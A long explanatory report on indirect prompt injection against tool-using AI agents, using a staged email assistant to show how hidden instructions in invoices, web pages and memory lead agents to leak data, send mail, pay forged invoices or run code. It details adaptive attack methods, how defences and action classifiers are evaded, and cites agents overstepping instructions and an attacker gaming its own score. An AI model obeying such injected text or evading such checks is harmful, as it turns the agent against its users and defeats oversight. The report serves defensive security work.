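# When AI Agents With Growing Tool Access Need Formal Red-Teaming

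## How an agent with tools is hijacked, and what formal red-teaming is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read data or change something, such as searching an inbox, sending mail, running code or paying a bill. Much of what an agent reads while it works comes from strangers, who can hide instructions there that make the agent act against its user. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find such weaknesses before real attackers do. The deployer, which is the organisation that connects a model to its own tools, data and users, decides how much red-teaming an agent needs and when.

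### Instructions and data in one stream

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output and puts the result into the next prompt. In practice, the deployer's program sends the model a text containing standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is the name of a function with its inputs filled in. Because the model can only write text, the program runs the function. It then adds the result, such as the contents of five unread emails, to the end of the text and sends it all to the model again.

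After a few turns that text holds the words of the developer, the user and whoever sent the emails. The program labels each part with its role, and makers train their models to give a tool's output less authority than a user's request, but the labels are only more text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Developers could fix SQL injection because a database can receive values separately from commands and never execute them. A language model has no such separation, and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

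In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models internally represent who is speaking. They put identical passages under different role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When text written in the style of a user's request was then labeled as tool output, the classifiers identified most of it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but a second experiment suggests that style is a cause. It tested a related attack in which forged text imitates the model's own reasoning. Rewording that text to remove the style but keep the argument cut the success rate from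 61% to 10%.

Training does stop many crude attacks. In the same paper, ordinary injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one of the models. Ye and colleagues suspect that models recognise familiar attacks rather than identify where the text came from, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads make it act against its user. Greshake and colleagues described it early, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), and when the target is an agent, it is also called agent hijacking. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a typical case with three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source the agent consults during the task. The attacker controls part of the source and never talks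 to the agent directly.

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the overriding instruction into the ordinary interface. A jailbreak is also an attack by the user, who tries to make a model break its maker's rules, for instance to obtain dangerous information. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about the subject, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intent the attack defeats. A jailbreak defeats the model designer's intent, while an injection defeats the user's.

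Confusing jailbreaks with indirect prompt injection can lead a deployer to misjudge the risk. A model's good score against jailbreaks is evidence about how it handles users who misbehave, but doesn't show whether a supplier's email can hijack the finance team's assistant. The techniques overlap, since an attacker can put jailbreak wording inside an injected email, as NIST notes. But the user is often the victim of an indirect attack, and the attacker needs no account or password, only a way to get text in front of the agent.

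### An email assistant in four stages

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant and extends its abilities in stages. At stage 1, the assistant reads and summarises the user's inbox. At stage 2, it can also browse the web. Stage 3 adds sending mail and editing the calendar, and stage 4 adds making payments and running code. An email arrives that looks like a supplier's invoice. It contains an instruction for the assistant below the visible text, written in white letters on a white background.

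The effect of that instruction depends on the agent's sources and sinks. A source is any channel through which an attacker's text can reach the agent, and a sink is any tool through which the agent can do harm. At stage 1 the inbox is the only source, and hidden text in an email can corrupt the summary, even though the summary looks like a harmless sink. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) reported that in July 2025 a researcher showed how to make Google's Gemini add a false security alert, with a bogus support number, to its summary of an email. The method has since appeared in real emails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes an October 2026 finding by the security firm Barracuda of an invoice email with a hidden block of text instructing the summarising AI to list a fake priority action, a change to a vendor's payment details. Both attacks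 work only if a person acts on the false summary.

A reading assistant can also leak data. Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send the user an email containing a hidden command. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email as relevant material and expose company data without anyone clicking on anything. NIST lists the display of images as one general way for data to leak. If the mail program loads an image from an address that the model wrote, the address can contain stolen text. A stage 1 assistant may therefore have a sink that its designers overlooked.

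At stage 2, the instruction in the invoice can direct the assistant to open a page on the attacker's site and put confidential text in the web address, which the site's log will record. The instruction can also be very short, because the page can hold the rest of the attack. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on a mock search application, where a comment hidden in a Wikipedia page led the model to look for a second, longer set of instructions. The attacker no longer needs the invoice, since any page the assistant visits can carry the instruction. Hostile content on such pages can suppress or falsify information as well as trigger actions, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026).

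At stage 3, an attacker can use the assistant to send email in the user's name. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical "Email-Bot" much like this assistant. In the example, a spam message makes the bot gather the private contents of the inbox and email them to the attacker. An attacker can also make the assistant write to the user's contacts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built a test in which the injected task was to email everyone the user had a meeting with, addressing each by name, with a link to supposed meeting notes. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that this and other new attacks frequently worked. If the recipients also have assistants, the emails can pass the hidden instruction to them, and the attack spreads by itself.

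At stage 4 the assistant can pay the forged invoice itself, so the attacker no longer has to fool an employee. The assistant can also download and run a program, which opens the user's computer to conventional cyberattacks. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an October 2026 case in which researchers at Salt Labs sent disguised code to Manus, a commercial agent with access to a Gmail account. Manus ran the code while decoding it and warned the owner only afterwards. The code was a harmless test, and the vulnerability has since been fixed. In a consumer survey that TechRadar cites, 36% of respondents had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

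Many assistants also keep notes from one session to the next, so an attack delivered in one email can affect later sessions. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a tool that writes emails for this purpose. The emails cause the agent to save a false "fact" about its user, leave it out of its reply, and act on it later. The full sequence worked in 87.5% of background runs against one open-source agent, OpenClaw, though the runs began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not test spam filters. One of the planted facts was a higher limit on daily transfers. If an assistant saved a note like that when it could only summarise, the note would still be there when the assistant was later allowed to make payments.

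The email barely changes from stage to stage, and the model doesn't have to change at all. As a rule of thumb, David C suggests estimating the possible damage by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an agent's resistance is the attack success rate, the share of tries in which the attack achieves its goal. Each of CAISI's hijacking scenarios pairs a legitimate user task, such as summarising this morning's mail, with a malicious one hidden in the data, such as forwarding that mail to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. Readers need to know what counts as a try to interpret the rate, because it can be calculated per attempt, with every run counted separately, or per scenario, with the scenario counted as lost if any one of several runs succeeds.

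The two can differ greatly. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts. They chose 392 because a published jailbreak study had compared one method's best result out of 392 with a rival's single attempt and declared the first method superior.

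An attacker who uses email can usually try many times. When CAISI ran five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If every task had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at all five, so the 80% figure reflects that some tasks were harder than others. The average also gave equal weight to tasks that would do different amounts of harm, such as sending a stranger an innocuous email and running a malicious script.

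### Four kinds of testing

People use "red-teaming" for every sort of AI testing, which *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls often misleading. The least formal kind is probing, in which a developer sends the assistant a few emails with hidden commands and watches what happens. This takes an afternoon and catches the embarrassing failures, but it leaves no record of what the developer did not think to try.

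A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich, comes with simulated office, travel, Slack and banking environments and a set of attacks to run in them. Because the list stays the same, a deployer can rerun it after every change and compare the results. But a fixed list also becomes outdated. Nasr and colleagues point out that the attacks in such lists worked against some earlier model when they were published, and a newer model may resist them but still be vulnerable to others.

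In an automated adaptive test, a program revises the attack based on how the target and its defences respond. It proposes candidate attacks, scores the results and varies the promising ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker up to 10 such rounds against an agent with its defence switched on. The attacker may redesign a pop-up and the pages it controls, but may not change the user's task, the agent or the defence.

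Formal red-teaming adds skilled people, who may use such programs, and terms that everyone accepts in writing before the work starts. The terms include a threat model, which states who the attacker is and what that attacker can reach, along with attack goals and a pass criterion. The team records every result. For the stage 3 assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who can send email but has no account, and the goal might be to get any private message sent to an outside address. The assistant might fail if that happens even once in an agreed number of attempts. Without a pass criterion, a team can find three working attacks and then argue about whether they matter. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that some red-teaming is meant only to show that a failure exists, not to measure anything. That is useful to an engineer but gives a manager little basis for approving a launch.

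Skilled attackers find weaknesses that lists of known attacks miss. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on one set of user tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest known attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Both rates are for the same Claude model from October 2024, so they can be compared with each other, but the 81% is no guide to current models. However, using skilled attackers does not by itself make an exercise formal red-teaming for a given deployer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes over 400 people making more than 250,000 attempts and finding at least one successful attack on each of 13 models. They attacked the organisers' scenarios, not any particular company's assistant with its own tools and data.

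Penetration testing is an established practice related to red-teaming. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes assessors who work under specific constraints and try to defeat a system's security features. NIST's *red team exercise* entry is broader and describes a simulated attempt, in real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The guidance in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, a copy of a NIST security control, also covers social engineering, the manipulation of people.

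An attacker manipulates the agent itself and may not need a flaw in its code. An assistant that already has permission to send mail, for example, can be led to send it to the wrong person. The same attack can fail one day and work the next, so testers have to repeat it and report how often it succeeds. Practitioners writing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, describe an assessment in July 2026 that kept much of the older testing discipline: test accounts, prohibited actions, stop conditions and a route for urgent findings. Starting from an ordinary user's chat window, they gained full control of the assistant's backend, and the agent did most of the work by finding its own way around obstacles. They sell such assessments, and outsiders cannot check their account because they do not name the product.

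### When to test formally

Formal red-teaming takes time and scarce specialists, and an assistant may gain a new tool every few weeks. Experts disagree about when a deployer must commission it in addition to informal checks and the vendor's protections. Some security researchers think only adaptive attackers can show whether a defence works, so any agent that can do real harm must be tested against them. Others consider the platform's own protections (training, input scanning, action blocking and confirmation prompts) sufficient for most agents. Others would limit access before testing anything, as Meta does with a rule against combining untrusted input, private data and outward action in one unsupervised agent. Some would set out in advance the conditions that require testing, so that the decision isn't left to a team trying to meet a launch date.

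## The view that only adaptive attackers can show whether a defence works

Security practitioners sometimes call structured adversarial testing the "gold standard" for defences against prompt injection. Most of the evidence behind this view comes from an October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, who never use the phrase. They claim that nobody has good reason to believe in a defence until capable attackers have studied it, revised their attacks to get around it and still failed.

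### Why passing a fixed test proves little

The argument starts from the premise that attackers adapt when an attack fails. If an instruction hidden in an invoice email fails to hijack a company's assistant, the criminal can reword it and send another. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Amy Chang, Cisco's head of AI threat and security research, describes attackers who respond to a refusal by adding context, reframing the request or escalating. Security engineers usually also assume that the attacker knows how the system works, so its safety cannot depend on keeping the design secret, a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883.

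A fixed list of attacks can't imitate an adaptive attacker. According to *Gandalf the Red* (2025), model providers easily block many of the attacks in public benchmarks, which makes the results too optimistic. Developers also train defences on known attacks, so a test drawn from the same pool mainly shows whether the defence has learned its examples. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, warned that static benchmarks give a false sense of security. Zou was speaking for Gray Swan, which hosts public red-teaming contests and so has an interest in promoting them as an alternative. But Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, quote the same warning from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, even though a model maker would benefit from easy tests.

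Passing a test is evidence that a defence works only if a weak defence would probably have failed. When weak defences routinely block nearly every attack on a fixed list, testers cannot use that list to tell them from strong ones. They have to look for attacks that nobody has listed yet.

Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and for years other researchers regularly broke the published defences against such changes with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago. They found that most developers either reuse old attack prompts or run a generic attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

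### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. Ten address injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks.

The defences fall into four families. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, and RPO adds wording that an optimiser has found to discourage harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that scan text and block whatever looks like an attack. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know, such as a hidden test task that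 the model will fail to perform if injected text has taken control.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attacker, all of which propose, score and revise their attacks in a loop. A gradient-based attacker uses the target model's internal calculations to find helpful changes of wording. This method is still unreliable for text, and the team used it only against RPO. A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model trained with rewards for texts that work. It had five tries per session, with feedback after each, and 32 sessions per sample. A search attacker keeps a pool of past attempts. One language model rewrites some of them and another rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries to the target. Human attackers write and revise their attacks by hand.

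The search attacker faced eight of the injection defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The table compares it with one standard attack template from AgentDojo. Both rates are the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and the search counts as successful if any of its attempts works. All rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

| Defence | Standard template | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
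|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. PIGuard held up best, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by almost half. The reinforcement-learning attacker also beat the defences outside the table, succeeding 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

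The results for another model, GPT-5 Mini, are the clearest evidence against relying on fixed tests. The standard template never succeeded against it, whether it had no defence or any of seven defences. The search attacker succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence. A deployer who had only the template's results would have seen no difference between the defences, though some did seem to help. Spotlighting, for instance, lowered the search attacker's success rate from 75% to 47%, but each search ran only once per scenario and results vary a good deal between runs.

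MELON is a good example of what adapting to a defence involves. It runs the agent twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the instruction probably came from the outside content, so MELON raises an alarm. Even without a description of the defence, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the first run. When the team gave it a description, it soon wrote injections that told the agent to disregard the injected instructions if it was only summarising the file, and its success rate rose to 95%.

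Filters have a different weakness because some attacks look harmless out of context. One text that got past Protect AI's detector read like an office memo and said that a new company policy required anyone rescheduling a meeting to delete a tracking file. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of ordinary mail.

Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. When the score depended on how likely the target was to produce a certain phrase, one attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score without showing whether the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the attacks by hand.

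They recruited human attackers through a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. Nobody told them a defence might be present. Together they beat all 40 challenges. The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and at least one participant succeeded in each. That comparison favours the crowd because it matches up to several hundred people against a single automated run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search had a higher success rate than the other two.

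Automated attackers have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained against defending models that were also learning to resist. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a public injection competition, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. People seemed to be the strongest attackers in 2025, but that may no longer be true. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it, so deployers cannot use it either.

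### Learning from failure or just trying again

An adaptive attacker usually makes many more attempts than a test that uses a fixed list of attacks, and the extra attempts alone would raise its success rate. If repetition rather than adaptation explains the results, a deployer could get the same information by running an old list many times.

In CAISI's hijacking experiment of January 2025, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, which is early evidence that better attacks matter in their own right. The target, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor had, so by the old tests its maker had largely fixed the problem. Repeated attempts during the final test are unlikely to explain the difference, because AgentDojo normally counts one attempt per scenario and the team scored its new attacks on held-back tasks.

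Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separate learning from repetition more directly. In their benchmark of 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender remembers nothing from earlier rounds, as might an email assistant in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 battles. After one round, attackers had won no battles against Opus or GPT-5.4 and 1% of those against Gemini. After 15 rounds, they had won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the totals were still rising. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, gives slightly higher figures, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%.

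For three of the scenarios, the researchers also ran an attacker without a memory. It had the same 15 attempts but could not see what had happened in earlier ones, and it won none of 36 battles. The attacker with a memory, which could learn from its earlier attempts, won 13 of 36. The sample is small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 battles that attackers had won against all three models. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the model that had originally lost, but in only 12% against the other two. Some attacks transferred much better, and messages that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. Similarly, CAISI noticed that attacks that beat the more robust models in the large 2026 competition tended to work on the weaker ones too. Even so, an organisation that tests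 its agent with attacks collected from a different model can find that few succeed when the agent is still vulnerable.

The benchmark is a limited guide to agents. The defending models had no working tools, and the researchers judged them on their written responses. Most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had only five battles, too few to rank the models.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) put 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 commercial models and ran nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can adjust to the model's replies. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of the single prompts but 24.7% of the multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.2% and 11.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro on 18% and 73%. A setting could matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn failure rate from 88% to 43%.

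However, three Amazon models did much worse on the single prompts than on the multi-turn attacks. An attacker who can hold a conversation could always open with the best single prompt, so the reversal suggests that the two sets of attacks differed in difficulty as well as in method. Cisco also tested base models, without the system prompts, filters and other controls of a finished product, and attacked them directly instead of hiding instructions in outside content. The results therefore apply more to jailbreaks than to hijacked agents. They do show that a low single-turn rate is a poor basis for choosing between models. Chang told Help Net Security that the protective layers in a finished product reduce the risk without eliminating it, but the study did not measure the reduction.

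### Advantages that real attackers lack

Few criminals have the advantages that attackers are given in these experiments. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and they let the search attacker see each filter's confidence score. AutoPI, the automated attacker that Damianakis and Psounis built, is given the user's exact request and a transcript of the agent's tool calls after every failure, and in one configuration it can make 601 attempts per scenario. Damianakis and Psounis call this set-up deliberately permissive and do not offer their results as an estimate of real-world risk. Someone who emails a hidden instruction to a company may never learn what the assistant did with it, and every failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice.

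The number of attempts is the weaker half of this objection, because some adaptive attacks can succeed with about 10 queries, and a criminal could send 10 emails in an afternoon. When Nasr and colleagues' search attacker succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The attacker in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) needed fewer because it builds a library of strategies on some models and then applies it to others. With about 10 queries per case on AgentDojo, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

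An attacker can also make up for missing knowledge by practising elsewhere. The attacks that CAISI's red team wrote for an office environment also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments. OpenAI tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that manages a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order an item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Many companies build their assistants on models that anyone can rent, so a criminal could practise on a similar assistant without alerting the target.

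Attackers may not need much skill either. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that ordinary coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three published defences, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%. This requires access to the code, which vendors of commercial filters usually keep private.

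The objection is right only as a warning about how to read the numbers. A 96% success rate for a determined attacker with hundreds of tries isn't the chance that a given company's assistant will be hijacked. A defence that such an attacker eventually beats may still make each attempt less likely to succeed. In one contest scenario, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Results for other defences were mixed. With Spotlighting, the share of successful submissions fell from 10.9% to 2.7% for Grok 4 but rose from 28.8% to 43.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

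Schulhoff, one of the paper's co-authors, takes a harsher view in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, arguing that filters do not even deter attackers, because contest participants kept going until they got through. But those participants were competing for prizes, and an attacker outside a contest who meets resistance can move on to an easier target.

How persistent an attacker the deployer should assume depends on what the agent can do. Few people would make 100 attempts to attack an assistant that only summarises mail. Once the assistant can pay invoices, 100 attempts is little effort for what an attacker could gain, and the attackers in the experiments are much closer to those the deployer should expect.

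### What it means when the attack fails

One working attack is enough to show that a defence has a weakness. Failed attacks show much less, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment of this kind can prove that a defence is robust. When attacks fail, the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the attackers tried and how many different methods they used.

Damianakis and Psounis have the most recent results, from November 2026. On Qwen3.6-35B, a model with public weights, AgentDojo's standard template succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios and the best adaptive attacker in 84.1%, a gap similar to the one Nasr and colleagues found. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the template succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and the best adaptive attackers succeeded in only 6, despite making more than 500 attempts at each scenario. A low score on a fixed test is therefore sometimes about right, but the two models'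 template scores were not far apart, and only the adaptive attacks showed how differently the models would hold up. The Haiku result is provisional, since AutoPI used a mid-sized open model to write its attacks, and a model better at writing them might have found more that worked.

An adaptive attacker can also search too narrowly. One rewarded only for success tends to settle on whatever worked first. In the same study, over 99% of one trained attacker's successes against Qwen3.6-35B included a claim of authority, and the attacker left many other techniques untried or unproven. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which the model resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. It resisted in only 36% when the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, so the general attacker had missed a weakness.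 Using several attackers helps. Jain and colleagues found about twice as many distinct successful attacks with three attacking models as with the best single one, although they also ran three times as many battles.

Automated adaptive testing need not be expensive. AutoPI's cheapest configuration made about 91,000 attempts across 946 scenarios in roughly 29 hours of GPU time. The researchers ran the model on their own machines, whereas a deployer would have to pay for access to a commercial model and write scenarios for its own tools. Still, most organisations that can afford to build an agent can afford this kind of test. Skilled human testers are much harder to find and pay for.

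Adaptive attackers are not always needed to show that a defence works, because some designs do not depend on recognising an attack. In CaMeL, for example, the system plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside content, so text in an email cannot add a new step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their search experiments because in most of their scenarios the attack would have failed however the attacker worded it. They add that these designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. Where a design does rule out an attack, how the system works is the evidence for it, and testing many rewordings of the injection would add very little. The case for adaptive testing is strongest when a defence relies on a model to tell hostile text from harmless text, as trained resistance and input scanning both do.

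## The view that the platform's own protections are enough for most agents

Large labs already attack their own agents continuously with adaptive methods. A company that builds its email assistant on a lab's model benefits from that work without commissioning it. On this view, most deployers should switch on the vendor's protections, keep the software up to date and leave adversarial testing to the vendor. Most of the evidence comes from the vendors' own documents, although Anthropic and OpenAI also tell customers to take their own precautions.

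### What a vendor can do that a deployer can't

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tests the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacking model then revises the injection and reruns the simulation several times before it produces a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so a criminal or a deployer's own testers would learn much less from each attempt.

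One attack found by OpenAI's automated attacker was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks the automated attacker had found and released that version to all Atlas users. A deployer that found the same weakness could add a filter or reword a prompt, but it couldn't retrain OpenAI's model, and its fix wouldn't protect anyone else.

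Attack success rates in the vendors' tests have fallen. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. It found that 10.7% of attacks succeeded with the original safeguards and an older model, Sonnet 4, and 1.4% with improved safeguards and the new Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that no attack succeeded in any of 110 browser scenarios with all protections on. The two tests used different attacks, so their results don't form a single trend, and Anthropic ran both on its own products.

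### What each layer does and misses

Vendors start by training the model to ignore embedded instructions. Anthropic puts prompt injections into simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when the text sounds urgent or official. Every product built on the model benefits, because training changes the model itself. Training helps least against attacks that look like ordinary work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, but below a list of chores it says that the assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. In testing with one user request, the attack worked half the time.

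Marking untrusted text is meant to help the model identify its source. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to put outside content only in tool results, which Claude is trained to treat sceptically, and to state where the content came from. It also recommends JSON, a data format that puts a special character before any quotation mark inside a text, so an attacker can't close the quotation early and make the rest of an email look like the developer's instructions. But the model may still obey instructions in a correctly labelled email. If a developer pastes an email straight into the user's message, it isn't labelled as untrusted at all.

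A scanner examines incoming content before the agent acts on it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a program called a probe runs on Anthropic's servers and checks web pages, files and other tool outputs for signs of an injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request. The suspicious text still reaches the agent, so the protection depends partly on whether the agent follows the warning. A stricter scanner would withhold the text, but it would also block some legitimate mail.

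OpenAI doubts that scanning can stop well-written attacks, because recognising one is much like recognising a lie, often without the context needed to check it. It therefore designs its products to limit the damage when an attack fools the model. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie to the worker, so a separate system caps the amount the worker can refund.

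Another kind of protection checks what the agent is about to do. Claude Code's "auto mode" approves file reads and most edits inside the project automatically and sends riskier actions, such as shell commands, to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool outputs so that text hidden in them can't influence the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations so that a hijacked agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. A fast first stage allows or blocks each action and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower stage reasons about the same information and may reverse the decision. If the action is still blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. In an interactive session, auto mode hands decisions back to the user after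 three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions without any attacker. In most of the misses that the team examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The slower second stage caused some of these misses. The fast first stage alone missed only 1.8% of the artificial attempts and 6.6% of the real actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which the second stage reduced to 0.4%. Anthropic accepted more misses because few people would keep using an agent that stopped at every twelfth step.

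Anthropic has its own red team, but it later benefited from hiring Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo had kept some of its attacks secret for the retest, so the improvement didn't come only from learning attacks it had already seen.

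Hiding tool outputs from the classifier is a drawback for an agent that handles payments. Suppose a user tells the stage 4 email assistant to pay this month's invoices, and one of them is forged. A classifier designed like Anthropic's would receive the request and the proposed payment but not the invoice. Without a separate list of known suppliers and their accounts, it couldn't distinguish the payment for the forged invoice from the genuine ones, and would have to block them all or allow them all.

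Asking users to confirm actions protects them less than it seems to, because people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, though they reject 39% of the longer plans Claude presents. In a controlled study, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped about 5%. The environment was artificial and the testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live system. Still, the study is good evidence against treating an "approve" button as a strong defence.

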